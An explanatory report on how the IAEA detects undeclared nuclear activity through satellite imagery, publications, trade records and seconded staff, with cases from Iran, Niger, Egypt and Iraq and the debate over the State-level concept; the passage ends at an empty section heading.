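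How often a satellite passes over a site can matter as much as how sharp its images are. In 2021 the company Planet had more than 180 small satellites in orbit, which together passed over a given place seven times a day on average. Planet's daily images are coarser, with pixels a few metres wide, and clouds block the view. The IAEA used these images to follow activity at selected sites when the pandemic kept inspectors away, and its analysts compared them with sharper ones to avoid misreading them.

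Near-infrared sensors are very sensitive to the condition of plants, so they can reveal vegetation damaged by a gas release or an explosion. They can also detect moisture on the roof of a disused workshop. Short-wave infrared, which has somewhat longer wavelengths, helps to tell minerals apart. Its main use for safeguards is at mines, waste heaps and ponds. The WorldView-3 satellite has supplied short-wave infrared images at a resolution of 3.7 metres since 2014.

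Thermal infrared images measure heat, which Lafitte and colleagues call the most relevant indicator of industrial activity, but it is also the hardest to locate precisely. The Landsat 8 satellite's thermal pixels are 100 metres wide, so each covers a hectare, and the heat from a small workshop would be averaged out with its surroundings. When Lafitte and colleagues wrote, thermal images were useful only for large plants, though several companies were advertising sharper ones.

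Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they can take images at night and through cloud. A satellite can cover a larger area at a coarser resolution. The resolution is about 25 centimetres over a square 3 kilometres wide, 3 to 10 metres over 50 kilometres, or 20 to 50 metres over 400 kilometres. The images are difficult to read because tall objects seem to lean and cast radar shadows, and analysts often need an optical image to find out what has changed.

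Radar is particularly good at detecting small changes. If a satellite records the same ground twice from almost the same position, a computer can compare the returning waves themselves as well as their strength. The two sets of waves match closely unless someone has disturbed the surface, for example by moving a row of casks. The same method measures sinking ground. If the wavelength is 3 centimetres, ground that sinks 1.5 centimetres adds 3 centimetres to the round trip, which shifts the echo by one full wave. Since a computer can measure shifts of a fraction of a wave, analysts can detect movements of a few millimetres under ideal conditions. A series of such measurements can reveal tunnelling, but not the tunnel's purpose.

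### From a request to a finding

An analyst usually starts with a question from inspectors or managers about a particular site. The analyst searches the unit's own library first, then the suppliers' catalogues. Old images are often the most valuable because they show what a place looked like before anyone suspected it, as with Fordow. If no suitable image exists, the agency can order a satellite to photograph the site at a chosen time, which is called tasking. The analyst and other safeguards specialists decide together which sensors to use.

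Buying satellite images creates two risks, and the IAEA blueprint addressed both. The first is that the supplier learns from an order where the inspectorate is looking, so SSC Satellitbild wanted only a few security-checked people at each supplier to know who the customer was. The second is tampering, since someone could erase an object from an image, shift its position or falsify the date. To guard against this, the company proposed buying a sample of images of the same places from a competitor, reprocessing some of the raw data and inspecting suppliers without notice. It is unclear how many of these precautions the IAEA adopted. They would not help if a supplier refused to sell at all, which became a real problem in 2026.

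Next, the analyst corrects the image for distortions and fits it to a map. Satellites often photograph a site at an angle, as much as 45 degrees from vertical, and without this correction a building could appear to have moved between two images taken from different angles. The analyst can then compare the new image with earlier ones, and check the number and size of the buildings against the state's declaration.

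SSC Satellitbild illustrated the process with an invented country, Alphaland. Newspapers report a secret nuclear site in its north, and the IAEA has no information about the area. Analysts buy a SPOT image from January 1999 and a coarser Landsat image from the previous spring. Both arrive within 48 hours, and fitting them to a map takes about a day. The newer image shows two large building complexes, a bright patch of soil that might have come from underground digging, and a runway that seems to have grown from 800 to 1,200 metres. The older image, which includes a thermal band, shows no warm water in the river. The analysts see a "strong possibility" of a nuclear site, although they can't say what type. The agency asks Alphaland for an explanation and orders sharper images from two operators, in case clouds obscure one set.

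The analysts in this story conclude too much. Large buildings, fresh soil and a longer runway would fit a mine or an army base equally well, and the only suggestion of anything nuclear came from the newspapers. Analysts who read such a rumour before looking at an image are more likely to see a reactor in it. Real analysts have made similar mistakes. One false alarm that Pabian describes was a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the base of a reactor but turned out to belong to a hotel.

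Review by others is a partial safeguard. Under the Swedish plan, analysts would check their own work and document the check, and the product would be approved or rejected after a further review. The finding then goes into the state evaluation. According to Quevenco, the IAEA routinely uses images to check what states have reported, plan inspections, follow changes at known sites and look for undeclared activity.

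### Iran since June 2025

Karen Steinmaus, then head of the IAEA's State Infrastructure Analysis Section, told Quevenco in 2016 that commercial satellite images were especially important for places the agency could not enter. The main one at the time was North Korea, where analysts used the images to follow work at Yongbyon and kept an inspection plan ready in case inspectors returned. Iran has been a harder case because the agency needs to locate a quantity of material there as well as watch buildings.

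When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that this could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to JNS. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA statement to the Board, 2025), but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. By then the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there, the unbroken record that seals, cameras and regular visits provide (Iran Watch, 2025).

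On 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle activity on commercial satellite images around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent there. The IAEA (2026) later reported to member states that, because of this activity, it had asked for access as soon as possible to check the design of the relevant parts of the complex and verify the material inside.

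In a confidential report later that month, the IAEA described activity at other bombed sites too, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The agency said that without access it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities", according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. AP (2026) reported that the agency also could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or how much remained at the bombed sites.

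In March Rafael Grossi, the Director General, went a little further and said the agency believed that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. That inference is reasonable, but it rests only partly on the images. The agency knew from before the war that Iran kept such uranium there, and the traffic showed that people were still using the entrance. The vehicles might have been carrying repair crews, building materials or the uranium itself. Optical images don't show what is inside a truck, and radar might reveal digging but not what is in the tunnel. Satellites also photograph a site only when they pass over it, so a truck can come and go between two passes. North Korea's hidden waste was bulky, but Iran's most highly enriched uranium weighs less than half a tonne, so one truck could carry it away.

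The agency's formal position stayed more cautious than Grossi's remark. According to All Israel News, the agency reported in June 2026 that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The two statements are compatible because Grossi was judging what was likely, while the report covered what the agency could verify.

The images gave the agency evidence of its own, which it had lacked in 1993. Its staff had noticed the traffic in pictures that any government could buy and examine, so Iran would have found it hard to dismiss the observation as American intelligence. That strengthened the request for access, but Iran still did not let inspectors in.

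A plant that Iran had declared shows the limits of imagery even more clearly. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the agency cancelled when the bombing began that morning. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnels. On 13 November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described another confidential report, in which the agency admitted that, seventeen months after the declaration, it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Commercial satellites had passed over Isfahan every day during that time.

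## How does the IAEA use publications and trade records?

Satellite images show buildings and vehicles but seldom what people do indoors. Publications and trade records sometimes fill that gap, because nuclear programmes employ scientists who write papers, and they buy equipment from suppliers. The IAEA began collecting such material soon after 1992, when its advisory group on safeguards considered using the public press. Jacques Baute, who became head of the agency's information division in 2005, describes this history in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management's *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018). He thinks the agency could have picked up several signs of Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s if it had been reading open sources. That is probably true, but it is easier to say in hindsight, knowing that Iraq was building calutrons.

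### From a plan to a division

*Improving IAEA Safeguards Through Enhanced Information Analysis* (1995), by Mark Killinger, who worked in the Department of Safeguards, set out the comparisons on which state evaluations still rest. For example, analysts might ask whether a state's declared uranium imports suit its declared plants. If a state imported an item useful only for an activity it had not declared, they would check whether the source was wrong before taking the matter further.

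Staff read a modest set of sources: a daily review of about 91 newspapers and journals, wire stories from the Carnegie foundation, abstracts from the Monterey Institute in California, and trade and defence periodicals. A computer program picked out items by keyword.

When the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, the agency created a centre for open-source work inside a division that had mainly processed nuclear accounts and looked after computers. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) describes how that division, now the Division of Information Management, hired and retrained staff for this work. According to the paper, the agency had gone from auditing declared material to actively collecting information.

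The change matters most for states with little or no nuclear material. Many of them have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual reporting and inspection. Baute writes that for these states, open sources and information from other states become the main way to judge compliance.

### The Physical Model

An analyst who reads that a country has bought carbon fibre needs to know whether the purchase matters. To find out, IAEA analysts can consult the Physical Model, an internal encyclopedia meant to cover every process that can produce weapons-usable material and the signs each one leaves. Agency staff and experts from member states wrote it in the late 1990s. Only the Department of Safeguards may read it, but *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool* (Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues, 2013) describes its structure. Each volume covers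 one step, such as mining, enrichment or reprocessing, and the 2008 edition of the enrichment volume has 222 pages. The entry for each process has up to ten headings, including specially designed equipment, dual-use equipment, materials, research and training, and by-products.

Killinger lists nine ways to enrich uranium, including the calutrons whose discovery in Iraq came as a surprise. Another is gaseous diffusion, in which a plant pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they pass through slightly more often. Each pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most the square root of the ratio of the two molecular masses, √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Going from natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 multiplies that ratio by about 1,250, which takes more than 1,600 passes even in theory. A diffusion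 plant is therefore huge and uses a great deal of electricity.

The left column of this table lists Killinger's sample signs of such a plant. The other columns are based on the chemistry and on other industrial uses of the same items.

| Sign | Why a diffusion plant produces it | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion barriers | They separate the gas | Almost nothing |
| Gas blowers | They push the gas from stage to stage | Many kinds of factory |
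| Uranium hexafluoride | It is the gas that the plant enriches | Another enrichment method, or production for export |
| Chlorine trifluoride | It cleans the equipment | Microchip manufacture |
| Hydrogen fluoride nearby | Leaking uranium hexafluoride reacts with moist air | Aluminium smelters, chemical works |
| Altered mix of uranium isotopes | Enrichment changes the mix | Contaminated imports, as Iran claimed |
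| Large power supply and waste heat | The blowers run constantly | Smelters, steelworks, data centres |

The Physical Model rates each sign as strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to the process, so barriers are strong evidence and a power line is weak evidence. An analyst can also use the table to decide where to look next. After a report of barriers, the analyst can search trade records for blowers, ask for images of the power supply and suggest that inspectors take swipe samples.

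Killinger's team turned the ratings into hundreds of "if–then" rules for a computer. Under one rule, equipment for assembling rotors counted as medium evidence of gas centrifuges. Another rule was to investigate a state that seemed to make uranium hexafluoride but had no reactors and did not export the gas. None of those facts is suspicious alone, but together they leave the gas without an obvious use. Adding up signs can overstate the evidence when they share a source, since five weak signs from one newspaper article are hardly better than one.

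In *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA Department*, Reed and Feldman (2021) think that specificity is too narrow a measure. Uranium hexafluoride scores low because several processes use it, yet any inspector would want to know about an unexplained cylinder of it. A centrifuge builder can make rotors from special steel or carbon fibre, so the absence of one proves little. They also point out that the model mostly describes plants already running at industrial scale. A machine for winding carbon fibre into rotors, for example, would be in a workshop, not an enrichment plant. This is a serious weakness because the best time to catch a secret programme is before the plant runs.

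The agency has been revising the model to add newer technology, such as laser enrichment, and the photographs that early editions lacked. In the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management, Boyer and colleagues from the IAEA also describe a program that draws the flows of a state's declared material as a river system, with wider arrows for larger flows. They demonstrate it on a fictional state called Middle Earth.

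### From a news item to a state evaluation

Collection is now largely automatic. A program called the Open-Source Information System continuously searches the web and stores what it finds for analysts to review and label, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024). The agency also pays for scientific databases, because common search engines cover only a small part of what is available.

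Most of the collected material is irrelevant. Barletta and colleagues reported that in 2009 filters reduced thousands of items a day to hundreds, which analysts then read. The most urgent items went to the whole department in a daily email, and others went to the staff who dealt with the relevant country or subject.

In 2009 the IAEA had too few people to translate everything it wanted and was testing machine translation. It also used regional collection centres that member states had helped to set up. Even a search with well-translated terms can miss relevant documents, because some languages have a word for "reactor" that is closer to the old English term "pile". Reed and Feldman therefore want the Physical Model to include the terms that specialists use in each language.

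Analysts also have to decide how far to believe each item. *Collection, Analysis, and Dissemination of Open Source News and Analysis* (Khaled, Reed and colleagues, 2014) explains that they assess both the source and the particular claim for accuracy, bias and relevance. They attach these judgements when they pass the item on, so the people who evaluate the state can see that a claim comes from, say, a company's press release. A plant operator's annual report may be reliable on how much fuel the plant used but much less reliable on why it closed for a month.

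The results go into "state files", which are used in the state evaluations. In 2009, the division was preparing more than 100 of these files a year. Open sources are particularly useful for checking parts of an additional protocol declaration that inspectors can't measure, such as research without nuclear material or plans for future plants.

### What machine learning does

In 2024, Schneeweiss and colleagues listed the division's machine-learning work. Its models classify open-source items and identify which are relevant, look for changes between satellite images, and match particles from environmental samples against the agency's database. Other models generate realistic but invented nuclear material accounts, which outside researchers can use to develop statistical methods without seeing states' confidential figures. Parada and colleagues reported that the agency had also built prototypes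 to rank new documents by relevance and assign each to a step in the Physical Model.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 outside experts, reports gains in finding and prioritising open-source information and in reviewing surveillance footage. But neither that summary nor Parada and colleagues give an error rate, which is the measure that matters for a filter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 items arrive in a day and 10 of them are relevant. A filter that keeps 95 per cent of the relevant items and wrongly keeps 5 per cent of the rest would cut the reading to about 260 items. It would also discard a relevant item every two days on average, without anyone noticing. The agency could measure how often a filter does this by having analysts read a random sample of the items it rejects.

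The workshop favoured small, transparent models for sorting text, and language models that cite their source documents. It concluded that AI cannot replace analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions. Some of its technical reasons are already outdated, including the view that AI "does not reason". A stronger reason for human control is that a government accused of cheating will ask how the agency knows, and a person has to be able to answer with documents. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* for its symposium of 9–12 November 2026 included both the use of AI and the oversight of AI tools.

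### Trade after the Khan network

In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The supplier was a network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who also sold centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein explain that the network exploited weak export controls and recruited suppliers even in countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls. The IAEA responded by setting up a trade analysis unit in November 2004. In *Unfair Trade*, Matti Tarvainen (2009), then head of the unit, admits that the agency had noticed weak signs in Libya but did not know whether they mattered.

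The unit's first specialists came from the IAEA's Iraq team, where they had reviewed every contract under the UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and other goods. Their new task was to bring together everything the agency knew about covert procurement, including networks that spanned many countries and so did not fit well into evaluations of single states.

Much of the daily work uses public statistics. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows Malin Ardhammar, who compares states' declarations with national trade figures and the UN's Comtrade database, checking quantities, dates, places, and the names of suppliers and recipients. Ardhammar's unit regularly watches trade in uranium and reactor parts, and looks at goods such as lasers, carbon fibre and pressure sensors case by case. If the agency finds a discrepancy, it can question the state or send inspectors.

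An analyst needs the right customs code to search these statistics. Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, which has about 5,000 commodity groups. The Big Table, a search tool built by the European Commission's research centre, connects items in the Physical Model to these codes. Versino and colleagues note that it also includes an old list of goods restricted for Iraq. Some of those goods have become too common for export controls but may still be useful as signs of nuclear activity.

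Trade codes are much broader than the items of interest, so a category that includes centrifuge-grade material will usually include plenty of ordinary goods. Comtrade gives national totals without naming companies, and analysts have to get those names elsewhere. But importing and exporting countries report separately, so if a state leaves an import out of its figures, the exporter's figures may still show it. The two sets of figures rarely match exactly even in honest trade, because of shipping costs and goods that pass through third countries. Khan's network sent goods through Dubai, and trade totals would have shown the shipments to Dubai more readily than the final customer.

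Trade statistics omit refused orders, which may be the earliest sign of a programme. A buyer who needs a particular pump will ask several manufacturers, and a careful manufacturer may notice that the stated use makes no sense. In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments to pass on information from companies about such enquiries, along with details of export licences the governments had denied. It had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007, and several were supplying information under strict confidentiality.

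Tarvainen sees good reasons for companies to help, since an illegal export can bring blacklisting and fines of up to $100 million. But the reporting is voluntary, and a supplier who knowingly works for a network won't report its own customer. In 1995, Killinger asked for data on denied licences. The agency's secretariat later proposed that the Board request trade information from all member states, but the committee considering the idea could not agree on any recommendation. In 2009 the IAEA still did not regularly receive the denials that Nuclear Suppliers Group members share with each other. Analysts can study public trade data on their own, but they depend on governments for much of the best evidence of attempted purchases.

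### The Niger documents

The agency has also used public information to test what governments give it. In late 2002 the United States accused Iraq of trying to buy uranium from Niger, and the IAEA asked for the evidence. About six weeks later, on 4 February 2003, it received copies of letters and agreements describing a sale of 500 tonnes of uranium a year. An Italian journalist had given the documents to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. American officials warned the agency that they could not confirm the reports.

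Baute, who still headed the Iraq team, soon found mistakes. A letter dated October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from the president, cited a constitution of 1965, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. The team then compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. It also heard Iraq's account of an official's visit to Niger in 1999. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Hans Blix as Director General, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", a conclusion outside experts shared, and that the specific allegations were unfounded.

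Parada and colleagues use a phrase from ElBaradei's memoir, "google searches and common sense", to describe the simplest kind of check on outside information. The phrase suits this case because the IAEA needed no secret source to expose the forgery. It did need the documents themselves, because a summary saying that Niger had agreed to sell uranium would have contained no signature or date to check.

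The finding refuted this alleged sale but could not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium in Africa. A British inquiry in 2004 defended Britain's version of the claim, saying it rested on other intelligence. The finding also did not prevent the war, which began thirteen days after ElBaradei spoke.

### Egypt's published papers

In 2004, IAEA analysts studied papers by current and former staff of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority. The papers described work on extracting and converting uranium, irradiating it in reactors and reprocessing it, and suggested that Egypt had not reported all of this to the agency. Inspectors then asked questions, visited the laboratories and took samples.

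ElBaradei reported the results to the Board in February 2005. Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material, including about 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride. It had also failed to declare experiments in which scientists irradiated small samples of uranium and thorium and dissolved them. The inspectors found no sign that anyone had separated plutonium. Egypt said it had understood its obligations differently and supplied the missing information. ElBaradei called the failures a matter of concern, but the Board did not find Egypt in non-compliance.

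Egypt had no additional protocol, but the papers gave the IAEA some of the research information that a protocol would have required Egypt to provide. Egypt could not easily disown the papers because they came from the people who had done the work, and analysts could ask about them without having to protect an intelligence source.

It is less clear how well this would work against a state trying hard to hide its work. Egypt's scientists published under their own names, which suggests carelessness or misunderstanding more than concealment. A secret programme can forbid its staff to publish, though an absence of papers can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb.

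Software can help analysts notice such patterns. Regine Schuler, an IAEA analyst, described a program that extracts authors, titles and institutions from technical papers and finds clusters of connections (Tabirian, 2015, *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation*). A group of reprocessing chemists who suddenly stop publishing, or start writing with metallurgists from a military institute, would deserve a closer look. Most of these changes will have ordinary explanations, such as a new grant.

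### False and planted sources

Someone who knows what the analysts read can try to mislead them. A state might plant papers that give an innocent reason for buying suspicious equipment, or a rival might invent evidence against it. Images can also be faked. Parada and colleagues recall that a Swedish state agency once hid a government headquarters in aerial photographs by covering the buildings with trees and fields. They warn that states could now use AI to forge satellite images to hide their own activity or incriminate someone else.

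*Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for the IAEA's 2022 safeguards symposium, recommends assessing credibility systematically, with the help of software. The IAEA workshop summary suggests specially trained AI models, fact-checking tools and better training for staff. Software that looks for traces of manipulation is useful, but forgers can test their work against similar software until it passes.

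Checking a claim against records that the forger does not control should remain useful for longer than looking for mistakes in the document itself. The Niger forger got a minister's dates wrong, and anyone with a current language model could avoid that mistake. It would be much harder to alter the genuine letters in a government's files, a trading partner's customs figures, or a journal that libraries have held for twenty years. An inspectorate can also save dated copies of web pages and papers as it collects them, so that it can detect later changes.

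Sources corroborate each other only if they are independent. Before the IAEA received the forged Niger documents, an Italian intelligence service had sent Washington reports of the same deal, which looked like independent support but probably drew on the same forgeries. AI makes it easy to create the same effect in public, with dozens of articles in several languages that all repeat one invention. Analysts therefore have to trace each claim to its origin before they count the sources that support it. Because this takes time even when the claim is false, many fakes could do damage without deceiving anyone, by using up hours that analysts need for real leads.

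## Who employs, trains and pays the analysts?

The IAEA needs skilled analysts to trace claims to their sources and interpret satellite images, but it does not pay all of them itself. Some hold regular posts. Others are young graduates or visiting specialists whose salaries come from a government, and consultants help with particular tasks.

### Regular, junior and cost-free staff

The IAEA fills its regular posts by open competition. Its vacancy notice *Satellite Imagery Analyst (P3)* (2025) offered a 36-month contract for a mid-level post. Its *Safeguards Information Analyst (Satellite Imagery)(P4)* (2021) offered a contract of the same length for a more senior post, with the first year on probation. Contracts can be renewed, but the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to keep permanent staff to a minimum, and professional staff normally leave after about seven years.

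Junior professional officers are between 18 and 32 years old, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that manages American support for safeguards. Its *Junior Professional Officers* lists open-source collection as typical work. The United States reimburses the IAEA for the American officers with State Department money, so only US citizens can apply for the posts it funds. One engineering post in the scheme came with a tax-free salary of about $74,000 and a paid move back to the United States afterwards (Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Associate NDA Systems Engineer JPO at the IAEA* (2023)).

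A cost-free expert is a specialist who works at the IAEA at a member state's expense. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Cost-Free Experts* explains that they have skills the agency's staff lack and do work its budget cannot cover, generally for two years. Most American experts get an IAEA contract, and the US government reimburses the agency for the full cost. Less often, a government or national organisation pays the expert directly or shares the cost with the agency.

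Three notices for US-sponsored posts show what the IAEA looks for: *Associate Satellite Imagery Analyst* (2018), *Associate Safeguards Information Analyst (Open Source)* (2019) and *Image Scientist and Technical Expert* (2021). Money from outside the agency's regular budget paid for all three posts.

| | Junior imagery analyst | Junior open-source analyst | Image scientist (cost-free expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
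| Education | Bachelor's degree, or equivalent training in a military, national or international imagery unit | Bachelor's degree in science, technology or non-proliferation | Master's degree, for example in data science or remote sensing |
| Experience | 2 years of image and map analysis | 2 years in non-proliferation, for example in nuclear research or export controls | 7 years, including machine learning |
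| Main work | Comparing images with state declarations | Reviewing papers, procurement and trade data | Improving optical and radar images, automating parts of the analysis |

For both junior posts, knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle was an advantage but not a requirement. The IAEA therefore has to teach new imagery analysts who lack this knowledge what a reprocessing plant looks like from above.

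American candidates for these posts apply to Brookhaven, a US laboratory, which evaluates them and sends the ones it approves to the IAEA. The agency interviews them and decides whether to take any, but it can consider only the Americans Brookhaven has approved. Brookhaven also tells applicants not to mention a security clearance anywhere in their documents. This suggests that a fair number of them have one, though the instruction may be ordinary caution.

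### Support programmes

Most of this help comes through Member State Support Programmes, which give the IAEA money, equipment, training and expertise. The first began in 1977, and 24 are now active, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. The American programme gets most of its money from Congress through a State Department account.

Britain's programme contributed more than £5 million in money and services between April 2021 and March 2024, as UKNNL's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* records. (UKNNL is the national nuclear laboratory that runs it.) That is about £1.7 million a year, spread over more than 35 tasks, so only a fraction of it pays for analysts. The programme has helped at almost every stage of the agency's analysis:

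- When the satellite imagery unit opened in 2001, Britain supplied an analyst with experience of interpreting images of nuclear sites. From 2003 it also helped to buy images and equipment.
- Two British-run centres collect open-source information for the agency. They send monthly abstracts of scientific papers in their original languages, along with country profiles and political updates.
- British specialists have helped to update the Physical Model and to improve the analysis of trade data.
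- Between 2021 and 2024 Britain provided three cost-free experts, trained inspectors and analysts, and analysed environmental samples at Aldermaston, where it also designs its nuclear weapons.

The IAEA issues a proposal for each task it wants done, and a government accepts or declines it according to its own priorities. This stops donors from inventing tasks, but tasks that no donor wants to support may go undone.

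The IAEA's proposed regular budget made up 57 per cent of the agency's expected funds for 2024–25, according to VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023). Most of the rest was to come from voluntary contributions. The agency's funds also cover aid projects in fields such as medicine and farming, so this split is a poor guide to how far safeguards depend on donors.

### Where the experience comes from

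Until about 2000, governments had nearly all the sharp satellite images of nuclear plants, so most people with years of experience studying them worked for governments. The most experienced imagery analysts probably still come from intelligence services and armed forces. The evidence for this is indirect. Under the 2018 notice, military imagery training counts as equal to a degree, and Britain had an experienced analyst to lend on the unit's first day. The dependence should be shrinking, because research groups such as 38 North have used commercial images to train their own analysts.

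Short contracts make the shortage worse. The Swedish plan of 2000 allowed three years for the imagery unit to become fully operational, which is longer than a typical cost-free expert stays. If an expert needs six months to learn the agency's files and methods, that takes up a quarter of a two-year contract. The expert then returns home with a good idea of how the IAEA searches and what it tends to miss. *The Evolution of Information-Driven Safeguards* (Budlong-Sylvester and Pilat, 2010) describes staffing and training as a management problem for the whole system, since inconsistencies arise without warning and following them up takes imagination as well as technical knowledge.

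Formal rules offer some protection. IAEA staff may not seek or accept instructions from outside the agency, and they must protect confidential information even after they leave. But under any rules, an analyst who hopes to return to a national laboratory in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Espionage in Iraq

UNSCOM, the temporary UN body in Iraq, relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. US officials later told the *Washington Post* that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that UNSCOM did not know about the operation and that it had nothing to do with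 banned weapons. The White House would not comment directly on the *Post*'s report, but the Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages.

UNSCOM had also eavesdropped, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to provide scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks in Iraq. The British helped decipher the intercepted messages. UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to listen, since Iraq was moving evidence around. But it had no scanners or codebreakers of its own, so it had to bring foreign intelligence services into its work.

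The Arms Control Association judged in early 1999 that the revelations might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998 and never returned. A UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. That alone would not have stopped the antennas hidden in equipment that Americans installed and operated. UNSCOM also needed its own technicians who could open the equipment and recognise what did not belong there.

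### How UNMOVIC changed the staffing

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999 and put Hans Blix in charge. The plan for UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000) made most staff UN employees and allowed cost-free experts only in special circumstances, with Blix's express approval. UNMOVIC would train its own inspectors and run its own imagery unit. Only Blix and one office would receive intelligence from governments, and the flow would be "one-way only". Staff could still tell a government what kind of information would help, which inevitably reveals a little about what interests the inspectors.

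In *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification*, Blix (2000) explained that only a limited number of states had given UNSCOM staff and equipment, so people stopped seeing it as representing the UN as a whole. UNMOVIC could hire its own staff and buy its own equipment because it received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds of Iraq's oil sales. Few inspectorates could copy this arrangement, since the money came from a country under sanctions that had no say in it. Blix also ruled out electronic eavesdropping, whether or not the Security Council's resolutions would have allowed it.

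A British minister told Parliament in October 2002 that the UN recruited all UNMOVIC staff directly and did not have to tell Britain when it hired a Briton (Hansard (2002)). The Mail & Guardian, however, reported that governments had provided about half the staff. Both could be right if governments proposed people whom the UN then hired and paid. The newspaper also reported that the staff included 27 Americans (about 10 per cent of the total), 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons.

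According to The Herald, UNMOVIC also kept a list of about 350 trained experts in 63 countries, who cost it nothing until it called on them. The list was a cheap way to have many nationalities available, but an organisation had to maintain it. After the Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007, a former official expected the list to deteriorate.

The accusations continued under the new arrangements. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused the inspectors of intelligence work, though he had much less evidence for it than in 1999.

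### The dispute over the State-level concept

The IAEA faced similar suspicions in 2012. It had traditionally decided how often to inspect a plant based on the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material there. Under the State-level concept, staff consider a country's nuclear activities as a whole and plan inspections accordingly, using all the information they have, including tips. Russia attacked the plan to extend this approach at the Board's June meeting, which shocked some of those present, according to *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012). In September the General Conference, where all member states meet, asked the Director General for a report.

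Russia made its fullest case two years later, in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (Berdennikov, 2014). Berdennikov accepted that the agency may use any relevant information, but objected that the Secretariat alone decides what to believe. He warned that intelligence services could use the agency to check their own reports and so turn the Department of Safeguards into "their branch". He wanted the agency to disclose the origin of all information it had not collected through inspections, and to defend that information in open discussion at the Board.

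Most of the people Hibbs asked in 2012 thought Russia's motives for objecting to the new safeguards were political. They mentioned Libya, Syria and the agency's November 2011 report on possible weapons work in Iran, which some feared could be used to justify an American attack. Russia had itself supplied tips about South Africa in the early 1990s and Iraq in 2002. Even so, Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, thought Russia was asking good questions. Russia's objection was partly about who did the analysis. Hibbs added that Russian diplomats knew senior staff from US government-affiliated laboratories and agencies had done much to shape the new safeguards.

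The IAEA Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states and replied in August 2014 with its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*. The Secretariat said that tips were a very small part of its information. Each year it received about 700,000 entries in nuclear material accounts, compared with about 150 reports of refused nuclear-related purchases. It admitted that some tips had lacked credibility, and assured member states that it always took its concerns to the accused state first. It also said that groups with mixed expertise carry out the state evaluations, and that each report has to pass the division, its director, the departmental committee and a quality check.

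The numbers are not really a good answer to Russia's objection, because one tip about a hidden plant can affect a finding more than 100,000 routine entries can. An American tip, for example, led the IAEA to investigate the suspected reactor in Syria. The layers of review are a better answer, because they make it harder for one analyst, or one government's former employee, to determine a conclusion alone. But all the review takes place inside the same department, so outsiders have to trust it.

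Russia's remedy would have required the agency to name its sources before the Board, and few governments would pass on intelligence under that rule. A less drastic rule would require the agency to show the accused state as much of the evidence as it can without exposing the source. In September 2014 the General Conference agreed by consensus that the agency must consult closely with each state on its approach. This did not settle how the agency should handle tips, and Russia complained in a later statement, published by Iran Watch, that the IAEA still had no clear rules for them.

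### Which remedies would help?

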